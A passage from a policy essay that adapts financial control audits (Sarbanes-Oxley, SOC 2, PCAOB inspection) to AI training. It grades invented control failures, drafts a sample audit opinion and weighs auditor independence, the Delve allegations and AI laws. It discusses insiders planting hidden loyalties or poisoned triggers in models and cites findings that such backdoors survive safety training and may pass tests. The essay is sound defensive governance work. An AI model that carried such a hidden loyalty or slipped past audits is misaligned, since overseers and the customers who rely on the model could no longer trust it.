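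| Threshold | Missing approval | Administrator's access | Missing fingerprints | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem affects more than 5 percent of items | No (2.5 percent) | Yes (about 6 percent of the year's changes fell in those weeks) | No (2 percent) | A single item may be enough to alter a model |
| Tests show that the model's behavior changed | Only if tests find something | Only if tests find something | Only if tests find something | A model with a hidden loyalty might pass the tests |
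| Anything without a complete approval record reached a released model | Yes, if the run contributed to one | Unknown, because the logs are unreliable | Yes, if a released model used the files | Almost every developer would fail every year |
| One person could change training goals without detection | Depends on the launch system | Yes | Depends on who could edit the files | It ignores two people who conspire |

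The last threshold seems the most useful. Like AS 2201, it concerns what could have happened, and it does not depend on counting items, but its terms need careful definition. "One person" should include any AI agents that person instructs. "Without detection" needs a deadline, which in finance is roughly when the company publishes its accounts. For AI training, the deadline should be before anyone relies on the model, including the developer's own staff, who might use it to write code or training data for the next model.

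Under this threshold, a developer whose chief executive could secretly waive every review would have a permanent material weakness. That grade would accurately reflect the risk, though many founders would object to it.

Developers should not each choose their own threshold. COSO allows regulators and standard-setters to define how severe a deficiency is, so public criteria for AI training could include a definition that applies to all developers.

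### Grading the three findings

The missing launch approval is probably no worse than a deficiency. The nine firms presumed that any exception in a control that operates less than daily was a deficiency, unless further testing suggested that the exception was unrepresentative. The auditor has already checked all 40 launches, so there are none left to test. However, the launch system's fingerprint check is a compensating control. If it worked, whoever started the run could not have used anything unapproved.

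The auditor still has to find out how the run started. If the approver agreed in a message and forgot to record it, the grade doesn't change. If someone started the run by hand, they also bypassed the fingerprint check. Anyone else with the same access could have done the same at any time that year, which would be a material weakness.

The administrator's access is a material weakness because it lets one person alter both the code and the logs, and so change what a model learned and hide the evidence. Someone who could alter only the code would leave a record in the logs, and someone who could alter only the logs would need an accomplice to change the code. At the hypothetical developer's usual pace, staff would have made about 240 changes in those three weeks, any of which might have concealed tampering.

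The grade could fall if the developer had kept a tamper-evident log and an outsider had regularly checked its fingerprints. An ordinary log with no sign of misuse would not lower the grade, because the administrator could have edited it. Proof that the administrator was on vacation would not lower it either, because they could have logged in from anywhere.

The missing fingerprints are harder to grade. Suppose the invented developer keeps its one billion documents in 50,000 files of 20,000 documents each. The 2 percent without fingerprints would be 1,000 files, or 20 million documents, and nobody could show that these were still the files a reviewer had approved. A single file could easily hold the 250 doctored documents that planted a trigger in the poisoning experiment.

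If the storage system prevented everyone from editing files after approval, the missing fingerprints would probably be a significant deficiency. If the people who assembled the data could still edit them, it would be a material weakness. The pattern of missing fingerprints would also help the auditor judge the failure. If they all dated from one afternoon and came from many sources, a program had probably crashed. If they all belonged to one employee's dataset, the auditor should suspect that someone had avoided the check.

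The auditor should also consider the findings together. The launch system was supposed to refuse any file without a matching fingerprint, so if a run used some of the 1,000 files, the check had a gap and might no longer make up for the missing launch approval. If the unapproved run used any of those files and the person who launched it could edit them, the combination would be a material weakness, because that person alone could have added doctored data and trained a model on it.

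### The possible opinions

Auditors can give four kinds of opinion, but not all of them are available in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit of controls.

| Opinion | Sarbanes-Oxley audit of controls | SOC 2 report | Possible case at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (clean) | The auditor found no material weakness | The description and controls met the criteria in all material respects | Someone forgot to record one launch approval |
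| Qualified | Not available for a material weakness | The company met the criteria except in a limited area | Staff could edit files from one data source after approval |
| Adverse | The auditor found at least one material weakness | The problems were both material and pervasive | One administrator could alter code and logs all year |
| Disclaimer | The company restricted the auditor's work, so she gives no opinion (or withdraws) | The auditor could not get enough evidence | Managers refused access to a research cluster |

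An auditor of financial statements can give a qualified opinion, which under PCAOB's *AS 3105* means the statements are fair "except for" a particular matter. *AS 2201* does not allow a qualified opinion when there is a material weakness in controls, so the auditor must give an adverse one, even if every other control worked perfectly.

SOC 2 leaves more room for judgment. According to Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, a company gets a qualified opinion when it does not meet one of its service commitments. An adverse opinion requires problems that are also pervasive. *AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, which concerns financial statements, counts effects as pervasive if, for example, they are not confined to specific items. Unreliable logs could easily be a pervasive problem in AI training, because an auditor uses them to test most of the other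 controls.

A disclaimer should not let a company hide bad news. Under AS 2201, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must give her reasons and describe any material weakness she has already found. She should not list the tests she completed, because this might distract readers from the disclaimer. Management's refusal to sign the written statements she needs counts as a restriction on her work. For SOC 2, the AICPA's guide includes a model disclaimer, the *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

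### Exceptions under a clean opinion

A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result, including any exceptions (the usual SOC 2 term for deviations). Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?* says exceptions are quite common in reports with an unqualified opinion.

Civilized Discourse Construction Kit (CDCK), the company behind the Discourse forum software, has published such a report. Its *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026) covers June 2025 through May 2026. Staff missed two of the four quarterly reviews of users' access rights, including those of privileged users, and two of four reviews of physical access to data centers. Schellman, the auditor, still gave a clean opinion. CDCK responded that it had set up automated reminders, but Schellman did not test them.

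The clean opinion may be reasonable, since CDCK has other access controls and runs discussion forums. But if an AI developer missed two consecutive quarterly reviews, an administrator could keep excessive access for almost nine months before anyone checked. Someone who read only the opinion would not learn about the missed reviews.

Sarbanes-Oxley reports reveal less about small problems than SOC 2 reports do. The auditor reports significant deficiencies to the audit committee and lesser ones to management, but only material weaknesses become public through her opinion. She does not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and she should not state that she found none. The invented developer's missing launch approval would appear in a SOC 2 report, but probably not in a public report modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley. For AI training, the SOC 2 practice of listing exceptions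 is better because readers could judge for themselves whether an exception matters.

### Matching the opinion to a training run

A Sarbanes-Oxley opinion covers only the last day of the fiscal year, so the auditor does not have to test a bad control if the company replaced it early enough for her to test the new one. The hypothetical developer could therefore remove the administrator's access in March and get a clean opinion for December 31. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covering the whole year would have to disclose the problem if it affected a control the auditor tested.

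Calendar-year reporting does not fit a training run well. Suppose a developer trained a model from October 15, 2026, to February 20, 2027. A Sarbanes-Oxley opinion for 2026 would cover only one day of the run, December 31. A SOC 2 report for 2026 would cover the first 78 of its 129 days. The other 51 would fall under the 2027 report, which would not appear until 2028, months after the model's release in April 2027.

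The PCAOB's general attestation standard allows an opinion as of a date or over a period, and companies already choose different periods for SOC 2. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026) covers twelve months of controls at a materials software company, while an earlier QuesTek report covered three. An AI developer could commission yearly reports with no gaps between them, plus a report on a shorter period for each major model. That period would run from the approval of the first dataset to the model's release, and the report would also cover any older checkpoint the model was built on.

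A developer would still have to delay release until the auditor finished or release the model before the opinion was ready. CDCK's auditor signed its report 32 days after the end of the period it covered, and QuesTek's auditor took 103 days. Testing controls during the training run would shorten the wait. The opinion also wouldn't cover any further training after release, so the report should state when its conclusions lapse, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

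### When a failure comes to light after release

Suppose the invented developer released a model in June and discovered in August that the administrator had too much access in March. If the auditor had already issued an opinion covering March, she would have to consider whether knowing this would have changed her opinion, though correcting the report would not alter the released model.

A company that finds an error in its accounts can restate them with the correct figures, although investors may already have lost money. An AI developer has no correct version of the model to publish unless it trains one. It can retest, retrain or withdraw the model.

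The grade alone should not decide which of these the developer does, because it reflects what could have happened and the right remedy depends on what did happen. The developer should first investigate, for example by re-running the training steps from March with approved code and data. If the results match exactly, the model could stay in use, though the report should still include the material weakness.

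If the developer cannot repeat the training, it could retest the model. The testers should have the weights and training data, because the team without them failed in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Even with that access, failing to find a hidden loyalty would not prove that the model had none.

Retraining offers more assurance but can be very expensive. If the lapse began on day 30 of a 100-day run, the developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat about 70 percent of the run. Training the suspect model a little more would be cheaper, but *Sleeper Agents* found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior in its test models.

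Withdrawing the model is the quickest way to limit harm, but it would disrupt customers who depend on the model, and it would not work if outsiders had already downloaded the weights. The developer could start by withdrawing the model from its most sensitive uses, such as government work and training other models. It should also check any newer model that was trained on the suspect model's answers.

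Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor SOC 2 requires any of these remedies for a model, so a developer should commit to them before release. After release, it would have a strong commercial reason to choose the cheapest one.

### A sample opinion

Suppose the auditor of the invented developer confirmed that the missing launch approval was a clerical mistake and that nobody could have edited the files without fingerprints. In a report modeled on SOC 2, her opinion for the year might read:

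> In our opinion, except for the matter described below, the company's controls operated effectively, in all material respects, from January 1 to December 31, 2026. They provided reasonable assurance that no change to code, settings, datasets or saved weights entered a released model without recorded approval from an authorized person who did not make the change. From March 2 to March 22, one administrator could alter both training code and its logs, and no other control would have detected such changes. The company trained two released models, named in the appendix, partly during those weeks. We assumed that the cloud provider applied the controls listed in the description. Our opinion does not cover later training or whether approved changes were harmless.

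The auditor could limit the exception to two models only if someone had compared the code from before and after those weeks and reviewed every difference. Without that review, a hidden edit might have stayed in the code and affected every later run, so she would probably have to give an adverse opinion.

A reader could infer that, for the other models, an insider would probably have needed to deceive or recruit a second person. The opinion would not rule out that someone did so, or rule out hidden loyalties in any of the models, and it would not imply that the administrator had done anything wrong. But a government agency choosing a model for sensitive work would have good reason to avoid the two in the appendix until the developer had repeated their training from March.

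## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

In an ordinary engagement, the company under audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The invented developer could lose its government customers over an opinion like the sample, so it would have a strong reason to prefer an auditor who wrote a more favorable one.

### When the audited company pays

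Suppose the invented developer pays an accounting firm $5 million a year. If the auditor reports the administrator's access in March as a material weakness, the developer may move to a more lenient firm. If she calls it a significant deficiency, her firm keeps the client, and probably nobody will find out whether she was wrong. Grading takes judgment, and even without a bribe, the fee gives her a reason to settle each doubtful point in the client's favor.

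Consulting work can make this worse. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other services to the company. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both at risk.

An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that changing who pays the auditor can help. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new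 arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The researchers made several changes together, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from payment alone. The repeat measurements probably mattered too. A supervisor of AI audits could have a second firm repeat some tests of training controls, such as matching code changes to approvals, but judgments about whether an approved change was harmless would be much harder to repeat.

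Accounting firms have reasons to be honest even when the client pays. A firm with hundreds of clients can lose them all if one audit turns into a scandal, as Andersen did after Enron. But that risk only deters a firm that expects its mistakes to be discovered, and a hidden loyalty in an AI model might go undetected for years.

### Sarbanes-Oxley's remedies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the company paying but tried to weaken the link between the fee and the managers whose work the auditor checks.

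Under section 301, the audit committee of a listed company's board appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. Committee members must be independent, so they cannot take consulting fees from the company. A chief financial officer who dislikes an audit finding can complain to the committee but cannot dismiss the auditor.

Section 201 bans the auditor from selling the client certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, running its internal audit and performing management functions. The audit committee must approve most other services in advance. For AI training, a similar ban would stop a firm from designing the invented developer's launch system and then giving an opinion on it.

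Section 203 requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step aside after five years. The firm can stay indefinitely, so the new partner takes over a client that the firm still wants to keep. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years.

Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Researchers often move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them, so a training audit would need a similar rule, probably one that covers moves in both directions.

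SEC rules also help protect against "opinion shopping", in which a company changes auditors until one agrees with it. A public company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the dismissal within four business days, along with any recent disagreements over accounting or auditing. The departing auditor must then state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's statement.

An audit committee would offer little protection at the hypothetical developer, because the founders control the board. The ban on consulting would still help. Public notice of the auditor's dismissal would also help, because it would alert customers and regulators even if the founders objected, but a developer without publicly traded shares would not have to file that notice.

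### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. The PCAOB now inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller ones at least every three years.

Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, many because they look risky and some at random. They read the working papers, question the audit team and judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The public part of the inspection report describes the flawed audits without naming the clients. Criticism of the firm's own quality controls stays confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

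An audit firm cannot choose its inspector or negotiate the inspector's fee. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the levy at $306.0 million for the year, of which public companies pay $280.3 million. The levy resembles the central fund in Gujarat, except that it pays for the supervisor, while each company still pays its own auditor.

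The arrangement protects the PCAOB from the firms it inspects, but not from politicians. Although the PCAOB describes itself as a nonprofit corporation (PCAOB, 2025), the SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget and rules. According to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, lawmakers dropped proposals to dissolve the PCAOB from their 2025 budget legislation. The 2026 levy is 18.4 percent lower than the 2025 levy, and the chair's pay fell by 52 percent, to about $323,000. Francine McKenna, who writes a newsletter on auditing, predicted that the cuts would hurt enforcement most.

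The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held several senior roles at the firm, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. That experience is valuable in a regulator, but it also means the chair now supervises a former employer. An overseer of AI auditors would face a harder version of this trade-off, because so few people know how to train a leading model.

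In June, Logothetis set out plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). One idea under discussion is to look less at individual audits and more at how firms manage quality overall. A board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that such a shift should let the PCAOB employ fewer inspectors.

In September, the board voted to ease QC 1000, its new standard for firms' quality controls (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). Supporters of a lighter approach can point to the PCAOB's own staff, who found that audit quality kept improving in 2025 (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

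For AI training, an inspector should probably keep examining individual audits, because an audit firm can have an excellent quality manual and still accept a false explanation for a missing training run.

The PCAOB also created five enforcement units in November, including one named "super intelligence", according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026). That unit does not oversee audits of AI models, because the PCAOB's legal authority covers the audits of public companies and brokers. Congress would have to extend that authority before the PCAOB could inspect an audit of AI training.

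### Who supervises SOC 2 auditors

No federal body inspects SOC 2 work. Supervision comes from professional standards, state licensing and peer review.

The AICPA's standards require a SOC 2 auditor to be independent of the client in fact and in appearance. She cannot take over management's responsibilities, for example by deciding which controls the company should adopt. But her firm can do some consulting for the client as long as management makes the decisions, a looser rule than the ban in section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley. The company's managers can also choose her themselves, keep her for as long as they like and replace her without telling anyone.

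State boards of accountancy license audit firms and can suspend or revoke a license. The boards mostly respond to complaints, and readers of a confidential SOC 2 report seldom know enough to file one.

In a peer review, one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work, usually every three years. If the reviewed firm does SOC 2 work, the sample must include at least one engagement of that general type. The reviewer can pass the firm, pass it with deficiencies or fail it. Unlike a PCAOB inspector, the reviewer is usually chosen and paid by the firm it reviews, so it has the same conflict of interest as an auditor chosen and paid by a client.

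### The Delve allegations

In 2026, a dispute over a compliance startup exposed the weaknesses of this system. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and similar certifications. It promised to use AI to get companies through them in days instead of months, and raised $32 million in July 2025.

Around December 2025, a few hundred Delve clients received an email saying that their confidential audit reports were fraudulent and had been exposed in a public spreadsheet. An employee of one client then compared notes with people at other clients and anonymously published the results in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026). The post alleges that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports share nearly identical text. It also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, in some cases before the client had supplied its evidence,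 and that audit firms then signed the results.

The author also alleges that Delve's platform offered the client ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, which the client could adopt with a click, and published a page listing the client's security measures before the client had done any work. By the author's account, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks and included a second certification and a 200-hour security test. When the client worried about passing, Delve replied that none of its customers had ever failed an audit.

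Delve denied the allegations, saying that it provides software and templates and that independent licensed auditors reach and issue the final opinions. The accusations come from an anonymous, dissatisfied customer. Similar wording does not prove fraud, because professional standards prescribe much of an auditor's opinion and honest reports therefore share many sentences too. But descriptions of different companies' systems, risks and test results should differ.

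If the account is right, the conflict of interest at Delve was worse than the usual one. The author alleges that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms. Such a firm would depend on the software company for almost all its work. It could lose hundreds of clients by offending Delve, compared with perhaps a few thousand dollars by offending a single client.

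The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a May alert in which the AICPA told peer reviewers to look for rushed timelines and heavy reliance on outside software. The AICPA also warned that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If the risk looks high, reviewers may select about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with each other and with those from earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to check its work.

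AICPA staff also planned to start contacting leaders of upcoming peer reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices from June 1. In some cases a specialist checks the peer reviewer's conclusions.

These changes are sensible, and comparing five reports should expose crude copying. But they would not have prevented it, because a peer review can come years after a report, when customers have already relied on it. The AICPA can also only discipline its members, and only the states can revoke a license.

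An AI developer could run into a subtler version of the problem. Software that collects approvals and logs from a training pipeline would save an auditor weeks of work, and its vendor might offer to draft the tests as well. If she accepted the draft, an insider who understood the software would know exactly what she was going to check. She also could not rely on comparing reports to detect copying, because there are so few leading developers.

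### Who counts as an auditor under the Accord?

The White House Accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not define who qualifies. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a large team for a year, and the other a consultant for a week.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on assessors' work. She also suggests accreditation "where appropriate". She argues that audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and evidence. Neither group, in her view, is automatically qualified to assess everything.

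Desai's proposal on conflicts of interest is milder than Sarbanes-Oxley. If a firm helped design the controls under review, she says its objectivity "deserves scrutiny", whereas section 201 would forbid comparable work outright. The ban seems better when the auditor is looking for tampering, because a firm that designed a launch system would be reluctant to report that one administrator could get around it.

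*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan's commentary for Federal News Network, also calls for rules. Sullivan is vice president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN, which sells SOC 2 and other audits. He argues that a credible market would protect the public and also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The price cuts that Delve's client described suggest that such undercutting is a real danger.

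Both firms would gain from rules that require developers to hire qualified auditors, especially if the qualifications resembled their own. Allowing only licensed accounting firms to do the work would exclude METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have had some of the deepest access to developers' internal evidence. But if the rules ignored accounting skills, the auditors might test models very well without ever having checked whether a list was complete. A team with both accounting and model-testing skills would be safer, with one organization responsible for the opinion.

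The December deadlines have also made the auditor's job ambiguous. The companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), whereas the auditor's task under the Accord is to assess controls. An accountant would treat these as different jobs. If the auditor watches training runs every day and alerts managers to problems, she becomes one of the company's controls and cannot give an independent opinion on whether those controls work.

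### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even a well-qualified auditor can reach only a weak conclusion if the developer shows her very little, and readers may not realize that it is weak. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which address this problem.

The last column of this table applies the levels to hidden loyalties, which their paper does not discuss.

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusion | Feasibility | What it might show about tampering |
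|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mostly concerns a particular system | The best of current practice | Whether certain tests of one model found anything suspicious |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Whether an employee acting alone could probably have altered training unnoticed |
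| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and coverage of all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | Whether the company's records agree with evidence it does not control |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Whether executives tampered with training and hid it |

A control attestation has features of more than one level. It covers the whole company, as an AAL-2 audit would, but an auditor who accepted the developer's run register and logs without checking them would be relying on the company as heavily as at AAL-1. Direct confirmation from a cloud provider and tamper-evident logs would strengthen the audit but not raise it to AAL-4, because executives could still get a harmful change approved by people who did not understand it.

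Stating the AAL on the front page of a report would be useful, because "the controls operated effectively" could mean very different things at AAL-1 and AAL-3, and a customer has no other quick way to tell which level applies.

Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favorable auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

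Several of the paper's authors work for organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI developers, so they too have an interest in the growth of auditing. However, their proposal would subject their employers to inspection.

### State laws and federal bills

American law so far requires little outside auditing of AI developers. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models, but neither law requires an independent audit. New York City does require one for a much narrower kind of AI.

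| Law | Who must comply | Outside audit | Start | Training controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Mainly developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Not required, but developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators | January 1, 2026 | Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes |
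| New York's RAISE Act | A similar group | Not required; a state office oversees developers | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks similar to California's |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | A yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | Enforced since July 2023 | None; the audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity |

California's law has some elements of a training attestation. The protection of weights must cover changes by "internal or external parties", which includes an insider who retrains a checkpoint. The law also forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about whether it follows its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It therefore creates something like management's assertion under section 404(a), but without the auditor's attestation under section 404(b). It has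 no comparable provision on doctored training data or changes to the scoring program.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor's report would have had to include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

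New York City's law on hiring software shows that requiring audits does not guarantee that they will be published. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. A law on training audits should define the covered developers and models precisely enough that developers cannot decide for themselves whether it applies.

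Federal measures are still only proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of training on request, and could not release a system without taking part in the testing program. These materials would give government examiners much of the evidence they need to look for tampering, but the bill is about dangerous systems and does not require tests of training controls.

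The VET AI Act, sponsored by Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would instead direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, and would leave developers free to decide whether to hire any.

Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June 2026 when OpenAI published a plan for federal rules and a bipartisan pair of representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were circulating a draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI's plan would write parts of recent and pending state laws into federal law. But at the end of September, Duball reported that Congress remained at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start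 again.

### Six clients

Six companies signed the Accord, and perhaps a few others train comparable models. A specialist firm that audited only leading developers would therefore depend heavily on each client.

The international code of ethics for accountants gives a way to judge how heavily an audit firm depends on one client. If a listed company or similar client provides more than 15 percent of the firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have another accountant review its work. After five such years, it must generally give up the audit. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories and each paid the same fee, each would provide about 17 percent of its income. The firm would need a seventh client paying that fee to bring them all below 15 percent.

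A large accounting firm would easily stay within this limit, because a $5 million fee is a tiny part of its revenue. But it may have other ties to developers. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller for the business version of ChatGPT in 2024, and Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its people. SEC rules allow an auditor to buy a client's products as an ordinary customer but restrict closer business relationships, and they would probably prohibit an auditor from reselling those products.

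Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Transluce charge developers no fee, but they still depend on them for access. An evaluator that loses access to one of six developers can no longer examine a large part of the field.

The small number of clients causes other problems too. Mascellino reports that under the Accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so an auditor's clients would jointly write the criteria she applies to them. If one firm audited all six companies, the same blind spot could affect every leading model. A long waiting period before evaluators can join developers would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might also discourage the few qualified people from becoming evaluators.

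An auditor could depend less on fees from large developers by also serving cloud providers, data vendors and smaller developers. This might create new conflicts of interest, since she would rely on evidence from one client to check another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organizations could combine their expertise in consortia. This would help a general accounting firm borrow AI specialists without depending on developers for most of its income.

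### Private auditors, government examiners or both

Governments could audit AI training themselves, just as public examiners inspect banks and can demand their records. They could also let private firms do the audits under public supervision, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does with the firms that audit public companies.

| | Private auditor, chosen and paid by the developer | Government examiner | Private auditor under a public supervisor |
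|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can pay specialists well, but few people know both AI training and auditing | Has security and intelligence experts, but usually pays less than developers | Can use private specialists; the supervisor still needs some of its own |
| Access | Depends on the contract | A law could compel developers to provide records and testimony | A law could guarantee access and let the supervisor settle disputes |
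| Independence | Could lose the client over an unfavorable report | Does not need the developer's business, but answers to politicians | Depends on who assigns and pays the auditor, and who appoints the supervisor |
| Liability | Clients, and sometimes other readers, can sue | Usually hard to sue for a mistaken judgment | Readers may be able to sue, and the supervisor can also fine or ban the firm |

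OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has capabilities no private company can copy, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense. This is true, and intelligence about an employee's foreign contacts could be very useful in a search for tampering. But most of the expertise it lists concerns what outsiders might do with a model, and tracing a change to a scoring program takes different skills. OpenAI also has an interest in dealing with one federal authority instead of many states.

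Governments can hire people with those skills. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the poisoning experiment. But training methods change so quickly that examiners would need regular experience inside developers to keep up. The developers would also keep trying to hire them.

Trump has expressed doubt about any outside inspection. Duball quotes him telling reporters that it is "very hard" for somebody to come in and get into such complex models. That fairly describes searching through the weights, but checking who approved a training run is much more like ordinary auditing.

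The strongest objection to relying on government examiners alone is that a model's hidden loyalty might be to the government. A president or prime minister could pressure a developer to make its models favor the ruling party, then appoint an examiner who would not look for it. Classified findings would make this easier to conceal. Unsupervised private auditors, however, depend on the executives who might tamper with training. Dividing the work between government examiners and private auditors would force a conspirator to corrupt both, unless the same people controlled the developer and the auditors' supervisor.

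The auditor's liability also needs care. A bank that lends on the basis of false accounts can calculate its loss, but a city harmed by a weakness that a disloyal model planted in its software might never trace the damage to its source. Audit contracts often cap what a client can recover, and a client whose founders had tampered with the model would be unlikely to sue. But if auditors faced unlimited claims, insurers might refuse to cover them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This seems reasonable if the protection excludes auditors who sign conclusions they did not reach themselves.

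*Outsider Oversight*, a paper on auditing algorithms, warns that companies could ignore an audit's results. Besides overseeing auditors, a public supervisor would therefore need the power to make developers respond, for example by barring a model from government work until its developer had fixed a material weakness.

Suppose a law required the invented developer and its competitors to pay into a common fund. A public supervisor would assign each developer an accredited firm for three years at a fixed price, and the developer could object only on grounds such as a conflict of interest. A second firm would repeat a tenth of the tests without knowing the first firm's results. Both firms would send unredacted reports to the supervisor, and a legislative committee with members from more than one party could inspect the reports under secrecy rules. The founders could still withhold records or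 lie to the auditor, but they could no longer dismiss her firm because she had reported this.

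## How well control attestation has worked in finance and on online platforms

Auditors have attested to American companies' financial controls since late 2004. The results suggest that attestation reveals some weaknesses at a modest cost. But at companies whose accounts later proved wrong, the auditor had usually judged the controls effective.

### Companies with and without an auditor's attestation

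Because small and newly listed companies are exempt from section 404(b), researchers can compare companies that need an auditor's attestation with companies that don't. The SEC published such a comparison in May 2026 with its proposal to widen the exemption. In this table, "weak controls" means management reported at least one material weakness at year-end. A material restatement corrects an error large enough to matter to investors.

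| Type of company | Auditor's attestation | Weak controls, yearly average 2021–2024 | Material restatements, yearly average 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (at least $700 million in publicly held shares) | Required | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Medium-sized | Generally required | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Small | Exempt | 41.8% | 5.4% |
| Emerging growth companies | Exempt | Not listed separately | 14.7% |

Small companies reported weak controls eight times as often as large ones. But they have fewer accountants and less money for software, so they would probably have weaker controls even if an auditor tested them.

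The restatement figures are hard to interpret too. Small exempt companies restated only slightly more often than medium-sized companies with an attestation, perhaps because many have little or no revenue and so less to misstate. Emerging growth companies had a much higher average rate, but that average includes 2021, when 31.4 percent of them restated. That year, SEC staff raised a technical accounting issue that affected shell companies created to buy other businesses. The rate for 2023 was 7.9 percent, although some restatements of that year's accounts may not have appeared yet.

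Companies have some choice over whether they are attested, which further complicates the comparison. Exempt companies can volunteer for an attestation, but fewer than 6 percent did so in 2024. Companies that expect a clean opinion have more reason to pay for an attestation, so comparing volunteers with other exempt companies would make attestation look better than it is. Some companies have also kept their publicly held shares just below a threshold to avoid the attestation requirement.

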